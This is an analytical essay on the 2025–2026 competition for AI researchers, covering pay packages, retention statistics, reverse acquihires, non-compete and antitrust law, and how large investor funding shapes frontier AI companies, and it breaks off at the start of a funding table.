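In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a deal worth about $14 billion, and put him in charge of its new Superintelligence Labs. It then made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of that year's hiring, packages were worth as much as $300 million over four years. Meta offered large cash bonuses and compensated recruits for shares they gave up by leaving, while rivals' packages typically consisted mainly of stock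 options earned over several years.

Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, accepted offers from Meta, as did Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's work on AI models. Pang's reported package of hundreds of millions of dollars over several years exceeded the pay of every top Apple leader except the chief executive, and Apple made no counteroffer. Microsoft also hired more than 20 people from Google, and xAI hired more than a dozen from Meta, whose offers Elon Musk called "insane".

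OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees take ownership of their shares sooner. Its stock-based pay averaged another $1.5 million for each of its about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. This average is among the best-documented figures from the round because it comes from financial data OpenAI showed to investors.

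TechSpot puts OpenAI's average stock pay per employee at 34 times what 18 large technology companies typically paid before going public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, stock pay equalled 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 15% at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 6% at Meta. The average does not show what a typical employee received. If 50 people had received $30 million each, the other 3,950 would have averaged about $1.1 million.

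The most famous figures are much less certain. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta denied reports of massive pay packages, according to Barron's' *AI Developers for $100 Million?*. Fortune (2025) described Altman's claim as one about compensation packages. The difference would be large, because a $100 million package spread over four years pays $25 million a year, while a signing bonus pays everything at the start. Altman was also trying to keep these staff, and he boasted that nobody significant had accepted.

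The Wall Street Journal also reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion. Tulloch turned it down but joined Meta a few months later. Because he refused the offer, it is poor evidence of what Meta pays. The figure of $300 million over four years also comes from press reports, though Pang's reported package makes it more believable.

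### The hiring round of 2026

In 2026 many of the best-known researchers went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public. In January, six months after raising about $2 billion, Thinking Machines lost several people to OpenAI, including its co-founder Barret Zoph and the researcher Lia Guy. Fortune (2026) took the departures as a sign of how hard it is for new developers of general-purpose models to compete with established ones.

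Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had been working on his own, joined Anthropic on 19 May, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's recruitment. A month later, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google within days of each other. Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer and a leader of Google's Gemini project, went to OpenAI after less than two years back at Google. Google had paid more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring him and part of his team back from the start-up Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Jumper went to Anthropic, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed.

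Lilian Weng announced on 27 July that she was leaving Thinking Machines. She said that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Two days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three senior colleagues left the company in August to found Discovery Loop. On the same day, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

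Chinese developers also recruit from each other, for much less money. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that more than 100 senior people left the large internet companies in a year, and that top pay reached 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's models, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. If pay follows compute, we would expect Chinese companies to pay less, because they have much less compute. Pay is probably also lower because OpenAI and Anthropic seldom bid for these researchers.

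### What the data on moves measure

The individual departures that attract attention are a small sample. The most quoted figures on the wider pattern come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which reported in May 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. It also found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

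SignalFire took its retention data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. It left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new, and it could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company. It did not publish the number of moves behind the ratios or say whether it had adjusted them for company size. Such an adjustment could change the ratios a lot. If 40 engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic and five went back, the ratio would be 8 to 1. But if OpenAI had four times as many engineers, its engineers would be only twice as likely to switch as Anthropic's.

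Press reports were still quoting these ratios in 2026, although the ratios describe the market before Meta's hiring campaign. SignalFire (2026) did not update them in its next annual report, but found that human resources and recruiting staff make up 9.2% of the workforce at frontier developers, a larger share than at established technology companies.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, down from about 12 in 2023. In 2025, Meta hired three for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

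An earlier analysis by SignalFire, as reported in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, put Anthropic's ratio at only 2.68, still ahead of OpenAI (2.18), Meta (2.07) and Google (1.17). SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) counted engineers of all kinds, whereas Zeki counted researchers and advanced engineers, so it isn't surprising that the ratios differ. Both SignalFire and Zeki rank Anthropic above OpenAI and OpenAI above Meta.

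These ratios depend heavily on growth. Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022 and by 27% at DeepMind. If two companies each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 70, the one that grows by 152% has to hire 1,590 people, or about 23 for each departure. The one that grows by 27% has to hire 340, or about five for each. People are equally likely to leave either company, so a high ratio does not by itself show that staff are loyal.

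DeepMind's specialists in language models and related systems probably grew in number while becoming a smaller share of its staff. Zeki also reported a net loss of these specialists, because they made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 departures.

### Whether money decides

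Money is one reason some researchers change employers. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues had left partly because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Axios reports that some researchers expect AI to take over much of their work and want to earn as much as they can while their skills are still scarce.

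Meta made the largest reported offers, yet several of its prized recruits soon left. Anthropic hired many more people for each one it lost, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he will not raise anyone's pay to match a competitor's offer. He thinks doing so would be unfair to other employees and damage the company's culture.

This doesn't show that people join Anthropic for its mission. A recruit might be offered $20 million by Meta and Anthropic shares worth $8 million today. If they expect the shares to quadruple, Anthropic's offer is worth $32 million to them, and they could choose it for the money alone. Anthropic was already attracting engineers from its rivals when SignalFire published its first figures, more than a year before the share sale, so the prospect of that sale probably doesn't fully explain the moves, though the shares could have looked like a good investment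 then too.

One unnamed source told Axios that Amodei was concerned about new people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. That would be a natural result of the company's success, since an employer that promises both wealth and a mission will also attract people who care only about wealth. It is hard to identify those people in an interview. 新智元 repeats an online story, which may not be true, about an applicant who deleted old posts supporting open-source software, rehearsed arguments against it and got a job at Anthropic for $1 million a year.

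Access to compute affects what researchers can achieve and what a company should pay them. Zuckerberg has called having the most compute per researcher a strategic advantage in recruiting. Someone who needs a large experiment to test an idea may well prefer that experiment to a higher salary. Colleagues matter too, as the moves from the AlphaFold team suggest, and so does the kind of work. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and were then asked to build products for Google. DeepMind also tightened its publishing rules, with a six-month embargo on some papers. Zeki's researchers think this may have led people to leave, though the only evidence is that the rules changed and people left at around the same time.

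Once several companies offer enough to make a researcher rich, another $5 million probably matters less than the work, the team or the compute. Most researchers at these companies do not receive offers that large, and an extra $500,000 could easily decide where they work.

### Employees' influence on their companies

Scarcity raises researchers' pay and also gives them influence over what their employers do. A developer that ignores a group of its best researchers could soon lose them to a rival. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) quotes an OpenAI investor who thinks chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep top researchers.

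OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had publicly criticized. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent audit bill in California. Employees say they helped bring about this change. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly criticized the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition on "pacing the frontier".

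It is hard to know how much of this was due to employees. Public opinion was turning against AI companies at the same time, and executives who expected regulation had reason to support bills they could help write. OpenAI says it bases its positions on how quickly its technology is advancing. The cancelled donation is the clearest case of employee influence, because staff had objected to that particular group, but Brockman may have had other reasons.

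OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Large share grants can make employees more or less willing to speak up. People who leave lose the shares they have not yet earned, but those who already own enough can afford to resign. Transferring shares sooner therefore made OpenAI's offers more attractive and its employees more independent.

Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. Mowshowitz reads the company's share-sale filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to hold the company to its mission. The employees would need the founders' agreement, so this power gives them little protection in a dispute with the founders.

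### What the bidding achieves

Bidding can move a researcher to a company where the same skill is more valuable. If a researcher's work is worth $60 million a year at one developer and $100 million at another, the move creates $40 million of value a year. If the figures are $95 million and $100 million, it creates only $5 million. The researcher's pay might still rise by $90 million, from $5 million to $95 million, and $85 million of that increase would be a transfer from shareholders. Frontier developers have similar methods and large compute budgets, so moves between them are often likely to resemble the second case.

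Bidding for researchers wastes resources, although the transfer itself does not. Companies employ recruiters, executives spend time visiting candidates at home, and teams lose people mid-project. In the second case, a delay that cost the old employer $10 million would outweigh the $5 million gain. The recruit's new colleagues may also resent earning far less. An expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer warned in 2025 that Meta could lose existing staff who felt undervalued.

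The unpublished knowledge researchers bring with them is most useful to a company that is behind. At least 39% of DeepMind's leavers went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which probably knew much of what they knew already. The 21% who went to Meta may have taught their new colleagues more. Over a longer period, high pay should also persuade more people to train as AI researchers, but some of them will leave universities to do so, and Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* considers this loss harmful to science.

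Meta's hiring campaign is the obvious test of whether expensive recruits produce better models. About a year after it, Meta's best model was still nine points behind Anthropic's on the Intelligence Index and level with one from Z.ai, which had far less money. In November, Meta's Muse Wonder trailed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 16 points. However, Meta has a more capable version of Muse Wonder, and it did better on cost with its small model.

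These results show that a very expensive hiring campaign did not put Meta in the lead within 16 months. It is unclear whether the campaign was worth the money, because nobody knows what Meta would have built without it. Meta also changed its compute, its leadership and its policy on open models during the same period, and some recruits left before they could have much effect.

A real improvement could also fail to show up in a ranking. If 60 researchers each made Meta's compute 1% more productive and their gains multiplied, the total gain would be 82%. On a $10 billion budget, that is worth $8.2 billion a year, well above the $4.5 billion that 60 people would cost at $75 million each. But by Mertens and colleagues' estimate of how scores on a broad knowledge test rise with compute, the same gain would raise a model's score from 50% to only about 55%. Meta could therefore earn more from its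 recruits than it pays them and still trail developers with better methods or more compute for research.

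## Team purchases, non-compete law and the effect on start-ups

A developer can also hire a whole team at once. In an ordinary acquihire, it buys a small company mainly for its staff, and the company usually disappears. In a *reverse acquihire*, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, calls this combination a "quasi-merger".

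### How a reverse acquihire works

Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI became the model for later team purchases. Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation less than a year earlier, according to *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (2026), published by the US National Association of Attorneys General. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, one of Inflection's founders, and about 70 Inflection employees. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. It kept its name and models and turned to selling AI to businesses.

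Employees can make less from such a deal than from a sale of the company. Suppose an employee owns 0.1% of a start-up. If a buyer pays $2 billion for all the shares, the employee gets up to $2 million. If the buyer instead pays the start-up $2 billion for a licence, the board decides how much to distribute to shareholders. An employee who doesn't get an offer from the buyer may end up with shares in a company that has lost its best people and most of its cash.

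Hiring a start-up's team and licensing its technology, instead of buying the company, may also avoid merger review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must report any purchase of shares or assets above roughly $130 million to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and wait before completing it. Hiring people is not a purchase of assets, and a non-exclusive licence usually isn't either, because the start-up can still use the technology and license it to others.

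A buyer may hire a start-up's team instead of buying the company to avoid the delay of a merger review, which can matter as much as the risk of the deal being blocked. A detailed review can take a year, and a team that arrives a year late is of little use to a developer trying to close a six-month gap. The buyer may also not want the start-up's product or its lawsuits.

### The main deals

| Start-up | Buyer | Date | Reported sum | What happened to the start-up |
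|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Turned to business customers |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 |
| Scale AI | Meta | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Stayed independent but lost large customers |
| Windsurf | Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Cognition bought the rest within days |
| Groq | Nvidia | December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Raised new money at a $3.5 billion valuation |
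| Poolside | Nvidia | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake | Continues under its founders |

Team purchases vary considerably. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, reportedly without voting rights, and hired its chief executive. Scale sold training data to Meta's rivals, and some of them, including Google, did not want to share their plans with a company that Meta half owned. Within about a month of the deal, Scale cut 14% of its staff.

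Windsurf, which made a programming tool, had agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion. When that deal collapsed, Google hired the chief executive, a co-founder and some 40 researchers and engineers, and took a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Google made no offer to most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees. Three days later Cognition, which makes a rival tool, bought the rest of the company and promised every remaining employee a share of the proceeds. It then laid off about 30 of them and offered the others money to leave.

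Nvidia has made this kind of deal three times: with the hardware company Enfabrica for about $900 million, with Groq, and with Poolside, which builds AI models. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) sets out the Poolside terms, drawing on a letter to Poolside's investors. Nvidia licensed the software used to build Poolside's models and offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees. The three founders are staying, and Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027. According to the letter, the deal is neither an acquisition nor an acquihire.

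Nvidia also invested $1 billion in what remained of Poolside, at a valuation of $12 billion. That would make Poolside far healthier than Inflection was after its deal, but the valuation comes from an investor that had just taken Poolside's technology and had reason to show that a real company remained. The comparison with Groq is less favorable, because Nvidia valued Groq's technology and staff at $17 billion or more, while investors including Nvidia valued the continuing company at $3.5 billion eight months later.

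Google may have made another such deal. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported the proposal in August.

### Character.AI from start-up to auction

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot they had built, and founded Character.AI. Its users talked to invented characters, most of them made by other users. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

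In August 2024 Google paid Character.AI $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology and rehired both founders and dozens of their colleagues. Character.AI bought out its investors with the money and largely stopped training large models of its own. Weeks later, a Florida mother sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to the company's chatbots. The parties settled. Other families and several US states also took legal action.

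Character.AI then lost a second set of leaders. Its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, left for Disney in September 2026 and expected some of the technical staff to follow, according to the company's announcement, *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026). Less than a month later, the company filed for bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. In CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, Character.AI's chief executive put more weight on legal and regulatory trouble.

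Character.AI's bankruptcy auction ended in early December. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the models with a bid of just over $32 million, as Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won certain legal claims and a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The court had yet to approve either sale, and state regulators were objecting.

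The two bids add up to about 2% of what Google paid in 2024. Two years of lawsuits and ageing technology explain some of the difference. Still, Disney's price for much the same kind of licence suggests that Google paid almost entirely for people. Shazeer, the main hire, left for OpenAI in June 2026, after 22 months at Google.

Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls the deal a complete failure. He argues that Google gutted the start-up, which helped make its own licence worthless, though he accepts that Character.AI's safety problems began before the deal. It is hard to disagree that the deal was a failure for Character.AI's users and later employees.

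It is less clear whether Google lost money. If it spent $50 billion a year on compute for AI, or about $92 billion over 22 months, Shazeer and his colleagues would have repaid the $2.7 billion by making that compute 3% more productive. As a co-leader of Gemini, Shazeer could plausibly have done that. Google would also have kept the improvements, and some of the team, after he left. But nobody outside Google can measure his contribution, and he took what he had learned there to a direct rival.

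### What the competition authorities have done

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used team purchases to get around merger review, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. He also said no single rule determines when hiring a team becomes an acquisition that companies must report, according to Mondaq's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*. In February, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which three senators urged the FTC and the Justice Department to review the deals.

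The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's deal with Groq is the furthest along of those publicly known. The department opened it soon after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Nvidia can correctly answer that its licence is non-exclusive and that Groq still exists, but Groq may be unable to compete as it did before losing its founder and senior engineers.

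US law gives the department two ways to respond. The first is the rule against evasion. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) explains that officials must disregard any arrangement companies chose in order to avoid filing, and judge the deal on its substance. But officials would have to prove that the companies intended to avoid filing, and the penalty is small. At about $53,000 a day, a year of fines would come to $19 million, around a thousandth of the price of the Groq deal. The Next Web considers the department unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal.

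The second is Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not companies had to report them. NAAG says courts applying it look at future competition as well as current sales. In *General Dynamics*, the Supreme Court found that a coal producer's past output overstated its strength because it had few uncommitted reserves left. NAAG suggests the reverse may hold for an AI start-up, whose tiny market share can understate what its researchers would have built. In 2023 an appeals court accepted that companies developing cancer tests were already competing, although only one had begun to sell a test.

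It is hard to prove that a start-up would have become a serious rival, particularly years later. Mark Zuckerberg allegedly wrote of buying Instagram and similar companies that "what we're really buying is time". The FTC still lost its case against Meta in 2025, partly because the market had changed so much since the purchase. When a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its team instead of buying it outright, the government must also first persuade a court that an acquisition took place.

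European authorities have been more willing to treat these deals as mergers. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's place in the market. The Commission did not decide whether the deal harmed competition, because seven member states withdrew their requests for a review after the EU's highest court limited such referrals. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also treated the deal as a merger and cleared it in September 2024, finding that Inflection was only a weak competitor. The Next Web suggests that EU rules may not cover these deals, because neither a licence nor a round of hiring is a merger by itself, but given these findings, the larger gap in Europe seems to be that start-ups with little revenue fall below the thresholds for review.

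### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has extended this to contracts signed in other states. A researcher at Google's headquarters can therefore leave and start at OpenAI immediately. The company can only make leaving expensive, usually by granting shares that employees earn over several years.

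California's ban on non-compete agreements has an exception that lets people who sell a business promise the buyer not to compete. A company that buys a start-up can use this exception to bind the founders. A company that only licenses the start-up's technology has a weaker basis for binding them, so it may find it harder to keep the team it paid for.

The FTC tried to extend something like California's rule to the whole country. In April 2024 it adopted a ban on nearly all non-competes, which it estimated would free about 30 million workers. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect. The FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025 and said it would pursue individual employers instead, which left the matter mainly to the states.

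British courts enforce a non-compete if it lasts no longer than the employer reasonably needs to protect its confidential information or other legitimate interests. DeepMind, which is based in London, can therefore keep some researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months. If a researcher's unpublished knowledge loses half its value every six months, only a quarter of that value remains after a year. In late 2025 the British government consulted on limiting or banning these clauses.

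### Trade-secret suits

A Californian company can't stop researchers from leaving, but it can sue if they take trade secrets. It has to show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that someone improperly took, disclosed or used it. A researcher's general skill does not count as a trade secret. It is fairly easy to prove that a researcher copied a file, but harder to prove that they used their memory of which experiments failed, because remembering leaves no record.

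Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited its engineers to obtain source code and knowledge of how it built data centres. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to revise it. The judge found that xAI had described misconduct by departing employees without showing that OpenAI had encouraged it or used the material. Apple's suit over OpenAI's questioning of job candidates, reported by Axios, concerns the hiring company's own conduct more directly.

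The threat of a lawsuit also helps explain why large companies pay for licences. Microsoft could have hired Inflection's staff and paid Inflection nothing, but it would have risked a lawsuit if the team had rebuilt its old system at Microsoft. The licence and the $30 million promise not to sue removed that risk and gave Inflection's investors a reason to accept the deal.

### Research on mobility

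Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that non-compete law helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology cluster around Boston. Massachusetts courts enforced non-competes and Californian courts did not, so engineers in California could take ideas from one company to the next, and an idea that one employer had neglected could succeed at another. Gilson thought this legal difference came before the more open culture that others had credited for Silicon Valley's success.

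Every employer would like to restrain its own staff while hiring freely from others, so none has reason to give up non-competes alone. California removed that choice for all employers by making non-competes unenforceable. Gilson did not recommend this rule for every industry, since companies may invest less in research if departing employees can take discoveries to competitors.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested whether workers there changed employers more often than workers elsewhere. They used a monthly government survey from 1994 to 2001 and looked at college-educated men in the computer industry. Living in Silicon Valley raised the share who changed employers in a given month by 0.8 percentage points, about 40% of the average rate. If 2% of workers elsewhere change employers each month, about 22% would do so at least once a year, compared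 with 29% in Silicon Valley.

Computer workers in other parts of California also changed jobs unusually often, as Gilson's argument implies. But Californians in other industries did not, although the same law covers them. The law seems to allow frequent job changes without being enough to cause them.

Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 it repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider antitrust reform. This allowed a cleaner test of how non-competes affect mobility. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors as they changed employers. It compared the change in Michigan with the change in states that still did not enforce non-competes, and adjusted for Michigan's car industry. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The drop was roughly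 twice as large among inventors with narrow specialities or skills specific to their employer.

The last finding probably applies best to AI. Engineers who have spent years planning large training runs are highly specialized, and only a few companies, nearly all of them competitors, can use their skill. An enforceable non-compete would leave these engineers with almost no other employers to choose from. It should also lower their pay, because rival bidders would have to wait to hire them.

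The comparison has other weaknesses. Both statistical studies measured how often people moved, not whether the moves led to better technology. Patent records would miss many AI researchers, who may change employers without filing a patent. Californian law cannot explain why Anthropic keeps its staff longer than Meta does, since both companies operate under it. An engineer who left a computer company in 1995 could often start a competitor with modest funds, but one who leaves OpenAI to do the same needs a great deal of compute. The same freedom to move may therefore lead to fewer new companies in AI and more transfers between existing ones.

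### What team purchases do to start-ups

A start-up that fails to become a frontier developer may still have a team that an established developer wants, which makes founding it less risky. Suppose a new laboratory needs $400 million and has a 5% chance of becoming a company worth $5 billion. Its expected value is only $250 million, so investors turn it down. If there is also a 20% chance that a large company will pay $1.5 billion for its team and a licence, the expected value rises to $550 million and investors fund it.

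Team purchases could therefore increase the number of independent rivals even if they remove some. Suppose investors fund 100 such laboratories, five of which would succeed, and large companies take the teams of half of those five. Two or three rivals remain, which is a gain if investors would have funded none of the laboratories without the prospect of a buyout, but a loss if they would have funded all 100 anyway. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how many founders and investors count on being bought out, which nobody seems to have measured.

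Investors also have to consider that a start-up that refuses a reverse acquihire may lose the same people without receiving any payment, since Californian law does little to stop them leaving. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year, apparently without any licence fee to compensate its investors.

The staff who remain bear much of the risk. People accept lower salaries at start-ups partly because they expect a share of any sale. After Windsurf, a sensible recruit would demand either more cash or a contract that also pays out on a licensing deal, in case only the founders leave. Start-ups with little money would then find it harder to hire, which offsets some of the effect of paid exits in encouraging founders. Cognition's treatment of Windsurf's staff and Poolside's decision to keep its founders may both be attempts to address this worry.

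The loss of a rival probably matters most when the rival supplies AI developers. If Inflection had kept competing, customers would have had one more chatbot in a market with several good ones. Groq designed chips for inference, where Nvidia has far fewer credible challengers, and cheaper chips from an independent Groq would have lowered costs for every developer that could buy them. Nvidia may well produce more chips with Groq's technology than Groq could have, but it has less reason to pass the savings on.

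## How thin moats draw in capital

AI companies can offer billions of dollars for a team because investors have funded them on a record scale. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than twice its valuation in February. Such a high valuation is odd because investors normally pay most for companies whose advantages will last, and rivals can usually match Anthropic's best model within months.

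### Why investors pay for short leads

Growth explains part of Anthropic's valuation. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Suppose an investor values the company at $1.5 trillion, roughly its value when it went public in November, and wants it eventually to earn $60 billion a year, a twenty-fifth of that value. At a profit margin of 15%, it would need $400 billion of annual revenue, about six times its third-quarter pace. It could reach that without any particular model staying ahead for long, provided that customers kept coming and the margin held up.

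An investor may also be paying for a small chance of a huge success. If a developer has a 20% chance of becoming worth $6 trillion and will otherwise be worth $300 billion, its expected value is $1.44 trillion, but an investor who buys at that valuation will most likely lose about 80%. Optimistic investors in rival companies also can't all be right. If the backers of four developers each give their own company a 40% chance of being the only winner, those chances add up to 160%.

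Some investors don't need the company to earn a lasting profit, because they can sell their shares first. Anyone who bought at Anthropic's February valuation and could sell at the November one made a large gain before it was clear how the competition would turn out.

Short leads also make capital more important. When rivals know much the same methods, the advantage goes to the one that can use them at the largest scale, so capital can partly substitute for a moat.

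### Capital in place of a moat

A developer can use capital to reserve compute before its rivals do. A developer that runs short can lose business, because a customer who hits a usage limit can send the next request to a competitor. In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini, according to the analyst Nick Patience.

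Buying too much compute is also dangerous. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic had to arrange capacity years before it knew how much revenue it would bring in, and that it planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If buying a dollar too much compute did as much harm as buying a dollar too little, a company should buy enough for its median forecast. Planning for the 10th percentile makes sense if buying too much does nine times as much harm per dollar as buying too little, which is plausible when overbuying could bankrupt the company.

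The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic rushed to sign new contracts after demand exceeded its expectations. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A developer with enough cash to reserve capacity early can avoid those prices.

Capital also lets a developer sell below cost to win customers. Narayanan and Kapur mention below-cost subscriptions as a practice that critics expect to end. If a subscription costs $30 a month to supply and sells for $20, the developer loses $240 on each customer over two years. If it then charges $40, it needs each customer to stay another two years to break even. The plan works if leaving is difficult by then. If customers can leave easily, they take the discount and go to the next company that offers one,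 so a subsidy does little to protect the developer from competitors unless it also makes leaving harder.

A company with large reserves can also outlast its rivals. If two developers each lose $10 billion a year, and one has $100 billion while the other has $30 billion, the second runs out of money in three years unless it can raise more. Investors who can see the first company's reserves may refuse to fund the second, so a reserve can be useful even if it is never spent. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. This strategy can work against a start-up such as Thinking Machines, but hardly against Google, which can pay for AI out of its other profits.

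### Commitments that deter rivals

A company can discourage rivals by paying for capacity early. Michael Spence, in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), argued that an established company might keep spare capacity so that newcomers would expect it to expand and cut its price if they entered. Avinash Dixit, in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), pointed out that a newcomer will believe this threat only if carrying it out would still be profitable after entry. Capacity already paid for makes the threat more believable because using it costs little extra.

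Suppose each unit of an AI service needs $30 of computing capacity and $10 of electricity. The price is $130 minus $1 for every unit sold, and a newcomer has to spend $450 on its first model. If the newcomer and the existing company choose their capacity at the same time, each sells 30 units at $70 and earns $900 after capacity and electricity costs. The newcomer has $450 left after paying for its model, so it enters.

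Now suppose the established company has already signed a contract for 50 units of capacity that it cannot cancel. Selling each unit costs it only another $10, so it will use all 50 even if a rival appears. The newcomer's best option is to sell 20 units at $60, which earns $400. That does not cover the cost of its model, so it stays out. The established company sells its 50 units at $80 and earns $2,000, compared with $900 if it had to share the market.

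The contract deters the newcomer only because the established company can't cancel it. If the company could cancel, it would save $30 on every unit it gave up, so it would cut back to 30 units once a rival entered. The newcomer would know this and enter. It would also enter if the company could rent its spare capacity to someone else at the full price.

AI developers can often rent out computing capacity they don't need. SpaceX, which owns xAI, built some of the world's largest data centres and then rented much of their capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. When compute is scarce and easy to rent out, a large commitment to capacity is a weaker threat than Dixit's model implies. Developers may also sign large contracts because they expect to need the capacity, and Anthropic's accounts contain no evidence that it wants to deter anyone. The contracts could still deter a start-up that finds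 the best data centres already taken.

### The funding of 2026

The table shows the main rounds, along with the merger that combined xAI with SpaceX and the planned spending of three large technology companies.

| Company | Date | Money raised or planned spending | Valuation |
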